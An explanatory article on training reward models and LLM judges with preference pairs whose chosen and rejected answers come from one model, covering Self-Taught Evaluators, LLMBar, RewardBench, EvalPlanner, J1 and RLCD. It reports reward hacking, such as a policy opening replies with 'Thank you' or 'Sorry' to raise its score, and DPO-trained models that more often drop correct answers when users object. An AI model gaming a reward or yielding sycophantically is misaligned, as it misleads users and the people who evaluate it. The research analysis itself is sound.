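# Making the rejected answer from the same model that wrote the preferred one

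## Preference pairs and the reason for using one model for both answers

A preference pair consists of an instruction and two answers to it, with the better answer labeled the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response. Developers of language models collect many such pairs because people can often tell which of two answers they prefer even when they cannot explain what makes an answer good. The developers use the pairs to train automatic evaluators, which can grade far more text than people could read.

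These evaluators are either reward models or LLM judges. A reward model takes an instruction and one answer and returns a number. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in words. It typically reads the instruction and both answers, writes out some reasoning and picks the better one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as distinct but converging, since developers use both to guide the training of other models and to pick the best of several candidate answers.

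Human labels are expensive, and as Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, judgments about older models' answers lose value once better models arrive. Developers therefore also create preference pairs artificially. In one family of methods, they deliberately generate the rejected response with the same model that wrote the chosen one. They use the same model because this affects what an evaluator can learn from the pair.

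### From a pair to a score

The usual way to train a reward model goes back to a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Write r(x, a) for the score that the model gives to answer a under instruction x. The probability that a is better than b is then

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Only the difference counts. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

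loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores one reward model gave to three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, which describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, and it scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

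If the correct sentence and the one-word error formed a training pair, the model would give the right label a probability of σ(0.01) = 0.5025, for a loss of 0.688, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. With the longer wrong answer, the gap is −0.18, the probability 0.455 and the loss 0.787. If training raised this gap from −0.18 to +3, the loss would fall to 0.049. The pair would also change the model less, because the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(gap), would fall from 0.545 to 0.047.

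The loss doesn't depend on how the model widened the gap. The model could do so by learning some physics, or by marking down long answers if that works on most of the training pairs. If an easy cue separates chosen from rejected responses, the model can learn it early, which leaves little loss to push it to learn anything harder. LLM judges are trained differently, often on written judgments whose verdicts match the label, but a verdict can also match the label for a bad reason.

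### When the label follows the writer

The easiest way to label preference pairs is to have a strong model write every chosen response and a weak model write every rejected one. These are labels by construction, meaning that they follow from how the developer made each pair, and no person or model has to judge the answers. One dataset from Intel, for example, pairs GPT-4's answers with those of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

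Labels that always prefer the stronger model's answer are right on average, but the writer then predicts the label perfectly, so an evaluator can do well by recognising the writer. A provenance cue is any feature that reveals which model wrote an answer. Liu and colleagues raise this problem for tests of reward models. Many of these tests pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and so favour reward models that prefer the strong model's style.

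Text carries strong cues about which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With four smaller open models, telling them to write plain text without formatting lowered the accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and the classifiers stayed above 90% even after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance.

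How much a single feature gives away has a simple formula, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's answers that show the feature, say bullet points, and p_r the share for the rejected model. A classifier that looks at nothing else, and guesses when both answers or neither have bullets, recovers the label with accuracy

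1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|.

If one model uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, an evaluator can identify the preferred answer 75% of the time from bullets alone, guessing when both answers or neither have them. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the models still differ in how often they use bullets. A small overall gap can also result from larger gaps that cancel out. For instance, one model may use more bullets in mathematics and the other more in code, and an evaluator that can tell mathematics from code can use both differences.

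The same reasoning works for whole texts. Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, and let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be their probabilities of writing the text y. Given two answers a and b, one from each model, the odds that a is the chosen one are p_C(a)·p_R(b) to p_C(b)·p_R(a). Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, this makes the best-fitting reward

r(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ),

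a result that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use to explain an odd finding. This reward is a detector of the writer. Quality enters it only to the extent that the two writers differ in quality, and so does everything else in which they differ.

Their experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the answering model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The open model OLMo-3-7B did this about 12% of the time before DPO. After training on pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, the rate was 35%. With the labels reversed, it was 0.6%. The pairs contained no overt examples of the behaviour, but Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as prone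 to it as Qwen3-0.6B.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that models were less safe when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model under training wrote the rejected ones. A linear classifier separated the two sets almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to near zero within the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way, gave fully harmful answers to 56% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 16% when it wrote both answers and a reward model picked the better one. Part of that gap may come from the labelling rather than from which model wrote the answers, since the rate was 30% when the same reward model chose among answers from eleven different models. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general benchmarks. The researchers also tried to remove the obvious cues from a similar dataset of mixed origin by matching length and relevance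 and stripping formatting artifacts, but none of this helped much.

There is also serious evidence for taking the two answers from different models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the preferred answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family to write the rejected ones, with model size as the only label. Across eleven benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had relied on much larger writers and a GPT-4o judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines such pairs with judged ones, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also describes training on such pairs. Curci and colleagues got worse results from this method. In their tests on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, data from fixed pairs of writers left the average benchmark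 score roughly unchanged (−0.14 points), while data from many writers with a judge's labels raised it by 4.8 points.

So a fixed pair of writers can still make a useful training set for a model that answers questions, since sounding more like the better writer may be a good thing. But an evaluator that has only learned to tell the writers apart is of little use when it picks the best of several candidates from one model, or scores that model's answers during training, because every answer has the same writer. The experiments above are only indirect evidence for this, because they trained answering models rather than separate evaluators. However, DPO minimises the same kind of loss as a reward model, with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the score.

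### One generator under different inputs

If the same model writes both answers, its identity cannot predict which one is labeled preferred. Its sampling settings are also a weak predictor. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart answers that one Llama model had written under two different sampling methods, and the best accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 50% by chance.

The most direct way to use one model for both answers is to sample several ordinary answers to the same instruction and rank them. Any mistakes are then ones the model made while trying to answer well. Tan and colleagues built their benchmark this way, sampling repeatedly from GPT-4o and pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. But the answers have to be ranked somehow, and their method requires questions with a checkable answer. It also discards every question that the generator always gets right or always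 gets wrong. The automatic checker failed some correct answers because of their format, which would have let judges rely on format instead of correctness, so they added a second model to catch those cases.

Open-ended instructions have no answer key, so people or a judge model have to rank the answers. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. The rankings can also be noisy. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) shows two sampled replies that both help a user with a plan to smear someone. The scoring model gave one a 0.577 chance of being better and the other 0.422, though the two differ little in quality. And a developer who wants to train a judge may not already have a good one to do the ranking.

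The methods in the rest of this field avoid the ranking by making one answer worse on purpose, so that the label again holds by construction. Write p(y | input) for the distribution of texts that the generator produces from a given input, x for the instruction and x′ for an altered version of it. The chosen response is normally a sample from p(y | x). The rejected response comes from one of these:

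- p(y | x′), a good answer to a slightly different instruction, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Used as an answer to x, it is an altered-instruction negative.
- p(y | x, bad prompt), an answer to the original instruction under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. With contrasting prompts, as in *RLCD*, the chosen response gets a matching prompt for good behaviour.
- p(y | x, chosen answer, "add an error"), a rewrite of the finished answer with a chosen kind of mistake in it, which is error injection.

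An invented example, with the instruction "How do I soft-boil an egg?", shows how different the results look.

| Response | Input to the generator | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | The instruction alone | Lower the egg into boiling water, wait six minutes, then cool it under the tap. The yolk stays runny. |
| Rejected, altered instruction | "How do I poach an egg?" | Crack the egg into a cup, slide it into barely simmering water and lift it out with a slotted spoon after three minutes. |
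| Rejected, contrasting prompts | The instruction, plus a request for an unhelpful answer | Just boil it until it's done. It's an egg. |
| Rejected, error injection | The instruction, the chosen answer and a request to add an error | Lower the egg into boiling water, wait twelve minutes, then cool it under the tap. The yolk stays runny. |

All four texts come from the same weights, so there is no strong or weak writer to recognise. But the same weights produce a different distribution of text when given a different input. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts in their own method "induce two different distributions", and they advise wording the prompts as similarly as possible so that the answers differ in little besides the intended quality. The best-fitting reward for freshly written answers is still a log ratio, but it now compares one model's probabilities under two inputs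 instead of the probabilities from two models.

The formula for a single feature also applies here, where p_c and p_r are the rates at which the generator shows the feature under each input. It was derived for answers written independently, but it holds without that assumption, so it also covers error injection, where the rejected answer copies most of the chosen one. Suppose the generator uses the word "always" in 10% of its ordinary answers and in 40% of its rewrites when told to add an error. An evaluator that marks down "always" then gets the label right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the subject.

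A feature like this, which comes from how the rejected answer was made but is not itself a fault, is called a perturbation artifact. Artifacts can appear even when the change is carefully targeted. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite answers to worsen one attribute at a time, and they note that other features can change too. For example, changing an answer's clarity can also change its length.

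## Answering a slightly different instruction

Side effects of this kind are smaller if the generator never has to write badly. The poaching answer in the egg example is well written but useless to someone who asked about soft-boiling. Its only fault is that it answers a different question, which an evaluator can notice only by reading the instruction.

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta built *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a method for training LLM judges without human preference labels. In its training pairs, the rejected answer responds to an altered version of the original instruction. Two later judges from Meta reuse these pairs.

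### From an instruction to a trained judge

The method has seven steps:

1. The researchers took instructions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral AI, sorted them into categories such as coding and creative writing. The researchers kept 20,582 from the reasoning category, because they expected these to be hard.
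2. Mixtral answered each instruction in the ordinary way. This became the chosen response.
3. Mixtral then wrote a modified instruction, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a high-quality answer to it. This became the rejected response.
4. A judge model read the original instruction and both answers, in random order, and wrote 15 separate judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict.
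5. The researchers threw out every judgment whose verdict disagreed with the label and kept one of the rest at random. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair.
6. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write the judgments they had kept, with equal numbers of "A is better" and "B is better".
7. The resulting judge wrote the judgments for the next round, and the researchers fine-tuned the original Llama model again from the start. They did this five times.

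In the paper's notation, altering the instruction and answering it are separate steps, but the printed prompt combines them. Mixtral is also shown the chosen response and told to write an answer that would not be a good response to the original question. The rejected response is therefore not quite a sample from p(y | x′), the distribution of Mixtral's answers when given only the altered instruction x′. Seeing the chosen response lets Mixtral copy its layout, which removes some cues, but may also add others, since Mixtral sees another answer only when writing rejected responses.

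The paper is slightly unclear about which model wrote the answers. One sentence says that each round's judge generates the preference data, but the paragraph on data says that Mixtral wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers. Mixtral also wrote the judgments for the first round, so the Llama judge didn't learn from its own judgments until the second. Starting with Mixtral's judgments raised the score. After one round, the judge scored 83.9 on the main benchmark when Mixtral had written both the answers and the judgments, 80.0 when Llama had judged Mixtral's answers, and 81.4 when Llama had written both.

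The filter in step 5 is weaker than it looks. If the judge gives the right verdict on a pair with probability p each time, the pair survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)^15.

With 15 attempts per pair, a judge that guesses at random keeps 99.997% of the pairs, and one that is right only one time in ten keeps 79%. This is useful when the label is right, because difficult pairs stay in the training set. But if the label is wrong, the filter selects an attempt that argues for the wrong answer, and the judge is then trained to write it.

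### The same recipe in an earlier benchmark

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had used nearly the same method to test judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of synthetic data for testing models.

For the 92 pairs in the GPTInst subset, Zeng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write a new instruction that was different from an original one but highly relevant to it. The new instruction's correct answer had to look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original, but be wrong for it. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the rejected response explains "bigger fish to fry". Zeng and colleagues also tried using ChatGPT to write the new instructions,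 but it failed almost every time.

Another 134 pairs, in a subset named Neighbor, use existing instructions. For each instruction x, the researchers searched the same dataset for

x′ = the instruction most similar to x, among those with similarity below ε.

They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The ceiling ε is meant to exclude instructions that mean the same thing as x.

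In the Neighbor pairs, a weak model usually wrote the correct answer and a stronger writer the wrong one, so a judge that prefers polished writing picks the wrong answer. In Wang and colleagues' training pairs, Mixtral wrote both answers, so neither should be consistently more polished. Zeng and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each candidate Neighbor pair from judges based on ChatGPT, and dropped the pair if most verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or discarded faulty ones. On a sample of 80 pairs, two expert readers agreed 94% of the time.

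Models used as judges at the time did badly on these pairs. Two public reward models picked the right answer in 17.9% and 38.1% of the Neighbor pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right on 64.2% of Neighbor pairs and 76.6% of GPTInst pairs. When the researchers added a few rules to the prompt, chiefly to put precise execution of the instruction first, these figures rose to 78.7% and 86.4% without any training. GPT-4 could already spot many of the mismatches but had been giving weight to other things.

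### The results of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested their judge mainly on *RewardBench*, a benchmark that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) had published a few months earlier. It has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat contains easy comparisons between conversational answers, Chat Hard contains trick questions and subtle mismatches, Safety tests whether the judge prefers a refusal where one is due, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

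| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| After round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| After round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| After round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |

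At the time, 88.3 was a strong result. GPT-4 scored 84.3, and the best openly available reward model in Lambert and colleagues' table scored 89.0. Taking the majority verdict of 32 judgments raised the Llama judge's score to 88.7.

The trained judge's gain over the untrained model is slightly smaller than it appears in the table. The untrained model's score of 75.4 includes a fifth category of older test sets at half weight, which the trained judge's scores leave out. Averaging only the other four categories gives the untrained model about 76.1, for a gain of 12.3 points instead of 12.9.

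Nearly all of that gain comes from Chat Hard, which rose by 25.3 points, and Safety, which rose by 22.3. Reasoning rose by 2.5 and Chat fell by 1.0. This is odd because the judge had trained only on reasoning prompts.

The Safety gain probably has little to do with altered instructions, since training the Llama model to compare almost any kind of answers seems to have raised its Safety score. Wang and colleagues also trained judges for one round on other data. Pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems raised the score from 69.2 to 79.4, though they contain nothing about safety, and pairs from WildChat's coding prompts raised it to 85.3.

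The judge improved less on tests that compare its verdicts with people's. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human votes, its agreement with the voters rose from 77.8% to 79.0% after the first round and was 78.9% after the fifth. GPT-4 reached 79.1%, so there may have been little room to improve, given how often people disagree about such answers. By category, agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding but fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on roleplay and from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing.

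On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, the judge's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the share of pairs it got right in both answer orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. After training, it still favored the second position. On RewardBench, it scored 91.1 when the better answer always came last and 85.5 when it always came first.

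### Comparisons with bad answers and with human labels

To check whether altering the instruction was worthwhile, Wang and colleagues asked a model directly for a bad answer to the original instruction and trained a judge on the resulting pairs. This judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained using altered instructions. Both scores are well above the untrained model's 76.1. A deliberately bad answer may be too easy to spot to teach the judge much, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation, and RewardBench may favour altered instructions for a reason described in the next part of this section.

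The comparison with human labels is closer. The researchers trained the same Llama model on about 10,000 labeled comparisons from HelpSteer2, using the same procedure of sampling judgments and keeping the correct ones. After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored 85.6, compared with 83.9 for the judge trained on synthetic pairs. After four rounds, it scored 87.0 compared with 87.7, and a fifth round on synthetic data raised the other judge to 88.3. The judge trained on human labels finished higher on Reasoning (85.1 compared with 81.0) but lower on Chat Hard (77.2 compared with 84.2).

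A conventional reward model, trained from the same Llama model on HelpSteer2's human labels, scored higher still, at 88.8. The claim "better than human data" is therefore true only of LLM judges trained in this particular way.

Wang and colleagues also mixed the two sources in different proportions and trained for one round.

| Synthetic to human-labeled data | Overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
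| Synthetic only | 83.5 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| 5 to 1 | 85.8 | 72.6 | 85.3 |
| 2 to 1 | 83.3 | 68.9 | 82.3 |
| 1 to 1 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 85.8 | 71.1 | 85.7 |
| 1 to 5 | 84.7 | 68.1 | 84.4 |
| Human-labeled only | 85.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 |

These results are not good evidence that combining human-labeled and synthetic data works better than using either alone. The scores don't rise or fall consistently with the proportions. The best mixtures beat human-labeled data alone by 0.2 points, while reshuffling the order of the answers moved the final judge's score between 88.3 and 88.9. Training a judge on HelpSteer2 first and then on synthetic pairs gave 87.0 after one round and 86.6 after two.

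### Half of Chat Hard uses altered instructions

Chat Hard, the category with the largest gain, consists mostly of pairs from LLMBar. In 226 of the category's 456 pairs (49.6%), the rejected response answers a different instruction. These are the 134 Neighbor pairs and the 92 GPTInst pairs. Wang and colleagues trained their judge on the same kind of pair.

The published scores show Chat Hard only as a whole, so the exact share of the gain that comes from these pairs is unknown. The untrained model got about 187 of the 456 pairs wrong, and the final judge about 72. If all 115 corrected pairs were among the 226, the overlap would account for 6.3 points of the 12.3-point rise in the overall score, so that is the most it could explain. The average of the other three categories rose from 81.8 to 89.7, almost entirely because of Safety.

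A judge's skill at this can vary a lot while the rest of its ability changes little. Lambert and colleagues report that Starling-RM-34B, a reward model, was right on 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 31.3% of the Neighbor pairs. A model like that could gain many points on Chat Hard just by learning to check that an answer responds to the question asked.

But the overlap can't be the whole explanation. Human-labeled comparisons from HelpSteer2, which don't use altered instructions, raised the Chat Hard score to 70.0 in one round, about as much as the synthetic pairs did. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reasoning prompts with WildChat's coding prompts, apparently using the same method, the score fell to 55.9. If matching the benchmark's method were enough, the coding pairs should have helped too.

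The test pairs were not in the training data, and a good judge does need to notice when an answer addresses the wrong question, so this isn't cheating. But half of Chat Hard measures how well the judge learned its training task, not whether it got better at other things. The overall score of 88.3 combines performance on that task with performance on everything else.

The same problem affects the comparison with deliberately bad answers. Chat Hard has 226 pairs made with altered instructions and only 47 in which GPT-4 wrote an unhelpful answer on request, so RewardBench favors the method that won. But these 226 pairs make up about an eighth of the overall score, so the two judges' accuracy on them would have to differ by 25 percentage points to explain the whole gap of 3.1 points. That is possible, since scores on these pairs vary widely, but it would be a large difference.

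### When the altered instruction is too close or too far

The preference label is correct only if the rejected response is worse for the original instruction x. If the altered instruction x′ is too close to x, a response to x′ may answer x just as well as the preferred response does.

Wang and colleagues' example of a judgment has this problem. The user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35%, with the same formula and steps in nearly the same words, except that one says "percentage difference" and the other says "percentage increase". The judge awards both full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then prefers the first because its term is more precise. A person would probably call this a tie. After filtering, a judgment like this teaches the judge to find a reason for preferring one of two equal answers.

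GPT-4 made similar mistakes for LLMBar. Given a question about why people feel remorse when they see their actions as immoral, it produced one about why people feel guilt when they believe their behaviour is unethical. Zeng and colleagues warn that an answer to x′ can still be correct for x if x and x′ are not different enough, and they relied on manual review to remove such cases. *Self-Taught Evaluators* has no manual review and sets no limit on how similar x and x′ can be. Its only safeguard is the filter on judgments, which keeps nearly every tie.

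The chosen response can also be wrong. In one of LLMBar's candidate pairs, the instruction was to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The response meant to be correct gave 144, which Zeng and colleagues had to change to 96. The rejected response explained the general formula, which was arguably more useful than a wrong number. Errors like this remain in a large training set that nobody reads.

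If x′ is too far from x, the label is reliable but the pair becomes easy, because an evaluator can pick the answer whose words best match the instruction. For example, word matching is enough to reject an answer about repairing bicycles when the question is about boiling eggs.

Even after a small change to the instruction, word matching can still be enough to pick the chosen response. In the pair about "smaller fish to fry", the chosen response repeats the user's phrase and the rejected response repeats a different one, so matching the phrase gives the right label without understanding the idiom. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often altered instructions by swapping a phrase for a related one, which word matching can detect. A harder pair needs an x′ that keeps most of the words but changes what the user wants, such as asking for a treatment's side effects instead of its benefits.

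Even a perfect supply of altered instructions leaves something out, as the formula for the best-fitting reward shows. Write φ(x′ | x) for the probability that the generator turns x into x′, and suppose that it answers x′ without seeing the chosen response. The best-fitting reward is then

r(x, y) = ln( p(y | x) / Σ φ(x′ | x) · p(y | x′) ),

where the sum runs over all the altered instructions. This reward is high for an answer that the generator gives much more often to x than to neighbouring instructions. It measures how specifically the answer belongs to x.

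The reward need not depend on whether an answer is correct. As an invented example, suppose the generator is asked how long to soft-boil an egg, and it answers six minutes 30% of the time and twelve minutes, which is wrong, 3% of the time. For neighbouring instructions, it produces the same two answers 1% and 0.1% of the time, respectively. The ratio is 30 for both answers, so both get a reward of ln 30 = 3.4. An evaluator that fitted these pairs perfectly would score the right and wrong cooking times equally.

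Training on such pairs doesn't erase the knowledge an LLM judge starts with. The formula only implies that the pairs do little to reward using that knowledge. But the rejected response is well written, so the text alone should reveal less about which response was rejected than a deliberately bad answer would, and response-only tests can check this.

Later tests partly agree with this analysis. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a version of Wang and colleagues' judge that scores 90.0 on RewardBench with an untrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on three other benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where the rejected responses contain natural errors by GPT-4o, the trained judge scored 48.3 and the untrained model 50.3. (A judge has to be right with the two responses in both orders to score, so guessing would give about 25.) The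 difference is seven pairs out of 350, which is too few to show that the training did any harm, but there is no sign that it helped either.

On FollowBenchEval, the trained judge scored 46.8 and the untrained model 44.4, a difference of five pairs out of 205. This result is more surprising, because the benchmark contains natural failures to follow an instruction, which training on altered-instruction negatives ought to help a judge detect. Saha and colleagues built it by sampling two answers from one model to an instruction with up to five constraints, such as a word limit, and pairing an answer that met all of them with one that did not. Noticing that an answer responds to a different question seems to be a separate skill from noticing that it misses a word limit.

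The RM-Bench result doesn't fit this explanation. The benchmark's wrong answers stay on topic and contain small errors, like the one-word change in the answer about Schrödinger's cat, yet the trained judge scored 73.6 compared with 64.9. The judge must have learned something beyond relevance. It may simply have become more careful and less dependent on the order of the answers, which any training on balanced comparisons could have caused.

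### EvalPlanner and J1

Saha and colleagues ran these tests to measure their own judge, EvalPlanner. Its training set combines 17,588 WildChat pairs, taken unchanged from *Self-Taught Evaluators*, with 4,141 pairs from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. For the MATH pairs, Mixtral attempted each problem several times, and the researchers paired an attempt that reached the correct final answer with one that didn't. The rejected answers therefore include ordinary mistakes as well as responses to altered instructions.

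The larger change is that the judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for evaluating answers to the instruction before it sees them. It then reads both answers and follows the plan step by step. First writing down what the instruction requires should make a mismatch easier to notice, though the researchers' stated aim was to avoid fixed, hand-written criteria. For each pair of answers, they sampled five plans and ran each one eight times, four in each order, for a total of 40 judgments.

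They also began using the wrong judgments instead of discarding them. After first fine-tuning the model on correct judgments, they applied direct preference optimization, with a judgment that reached the right verdict as the preferred text and one that reached the wrong verdict as the rejected text. They then ran a second round with new pairs and judgments from the improved model.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the same mixture of about 17,000 WildChat pairs and 5,000 from MATH, but changed the training again. The judge writes a group of judgments for each pair. Each judgment earns 1 point for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and training makes the judgments that beat the group's average more likely. The judge keeps writing new judgments as it improves, instead of learning from a fixed collection. The researchers also tried giving the point only if the judge was right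 with the pair shown in both orders. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on one set of pairs.

The table gives scores for the judges with 70 billion parameters. The Llama 3.1 scores come from Saha and colleagues, and the Llama 3.3 scores come from Whitehouse and colleagues. The last column shows agreement with about 10,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models.

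| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 84.0 | 64.9 | 50.3 | 44.4 | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 90.0 | 73.6 | 48.3 | 46.8 | – |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.1 | 93.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 56.6 | – |
| Llama 3.3, untrained | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.3 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
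| J1 from Llama 3.3 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 66.3 |

EvalPlanner and J1 improved on FollowBenchEval and, when they started from Llama 3.3, on JudgeBench, where the older judge had not. Both also had the mathematics pairs and better training methods, so altered instructions can't explain all of the improvement. One of Saha and colleagues' experiments suggests that they explain only a modest share. Training EvalPlanner on 2,500 mathematics prompts, with no altered instructions, raised its RewardBench score from 84.0 to 90.5. Adding 2,500 WildChat prompts raised it to 92.3, and part of that gain may come from having twice as much data.

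The RewardBench scores are also weaker evidence about J1 than the other columns, because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which version of their model to report, and because half of Chat Hard still resembles most of the training data.

Agreement with human votes hardly changed. J1 gained 0.4 points over the untrained Llama 3.3, and EvalPlanner lost 0.3. Other strong judges score similarly on this test (67.1 for GPT-4o and 68.0 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model), so perhaps no judge can do much better on votes this noisy. But on a companion set of about 12,700 pairs, where one answer is verifiably correct and the other is not, training raised J1's score from 65.7 to 72.9. The training seems to have made the judge better at finding errors without bringing it closer to people's preferences.

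A small model can improve on RewardBench while getting worse on other tests. The 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored 13.5 points higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3.1 model it was trained from, but 0.9 lower on human votes, about 2 lower on pairs with a verifiable answer and 2.1 lower on JudgeBench. J1, trained from the same model on the same pairs, improved on all four, including by 3.9 points on human votes. The pairs could improve a small judge, but whether they did depended on the training method, and RewardBench alone would not have shown the difference.

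## Prompting one model for good and for bad behaviour

Asking a model for a bad answer is an older idea than altering the instruction. In the comparison from *Self-Taught Evaluators*, asking for a bad answer produced the weaker judge, but only the rejected response came from a special prompt. RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation), which Yang and colleagues published in July 2023, uses special prompts for both answers, one for good behaviour and one for bad.

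### From two prompts to a trained model

RLCD starts with a base model and conversations that stop where the assistant should reply. The base model can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

1. The researchers make two copies of each conversation. Just before the reply, they add a short description of good behaviour to one copy and the opposite description to the other.
2. The base model writes one reply to each copy.
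3. The reply to the positive prompt becomes the chosen response and the reply to the negative prompt becomes the rejected one. Nobody checks either.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base model on these pairs to make a reward model.
5. The base model then writes replies to similar conversations, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

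The descriptions stand in parentheses after the word "Assistant", which introduces the reply. These are four of the pairs:

| Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|
| (harmless response) | (harmful response) |
| (helpful, honest, inoffensive response) | (unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response) |
| (simulating a very kind person) | (simulating a really evil person) |
| (giving a helpful response) | (giving an unhelpful response) |

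To sharpen the contrast, the researchers also give the assistant's earlier replies the opposite description. When they prompt for an ethical reply, they describe the earlier ones as unethical.

In the conversation about smearing someone, two ordinary samples from the model both helped the user. When given contrasting prompts, the same model wrote one reply that begins "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and another that encourages the user and ends with "Remember, the Internet never forgets!"

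### Why the prompts should differ in only one way

Yang and colleagues say the prompts should be worded as similarly as possible while producing replies that differ as much as possible in the wanted attribute.

The first rule protects the label. In a simplified model from their appendix, the quality of a reply follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompt sets its mean. If the two means are d apart, the label is right with probability

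Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for d = 0, 76% for d = 1 and 98% for d = 3.

The second rule limits unintended cues. If the positive prompt were a long, courteous paragraph and the negative prompt a curt order, the replies might also differ in length and tone, and a reward model could learn those differences instead. Changing only one word makes such differences less likely. The researchers recommend putting more effort into this rule than into the first, because RLCD amplified even small hints in the prompts.

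When the prompts mentioned politeness, the model in training quickly learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those mentions. Wording the two opposite prompts similarly had not prevented the problem, because asking for politeness changes how often a model says "sorry" even when the rest of the wording matches closely.

The second rule also means that the reward model learns little from the pairs about any quality that neither prompt mentions. When the researchers used only prompt pairs like "harmless" and "harmful", the trained model often gave replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. GPT-4 still judged its replies less harmful in about 80% of comparisons with those of a model trained on AI feedback, the main rival method. Several of the prompt pairs in the main experiments mention helpfulness as well.

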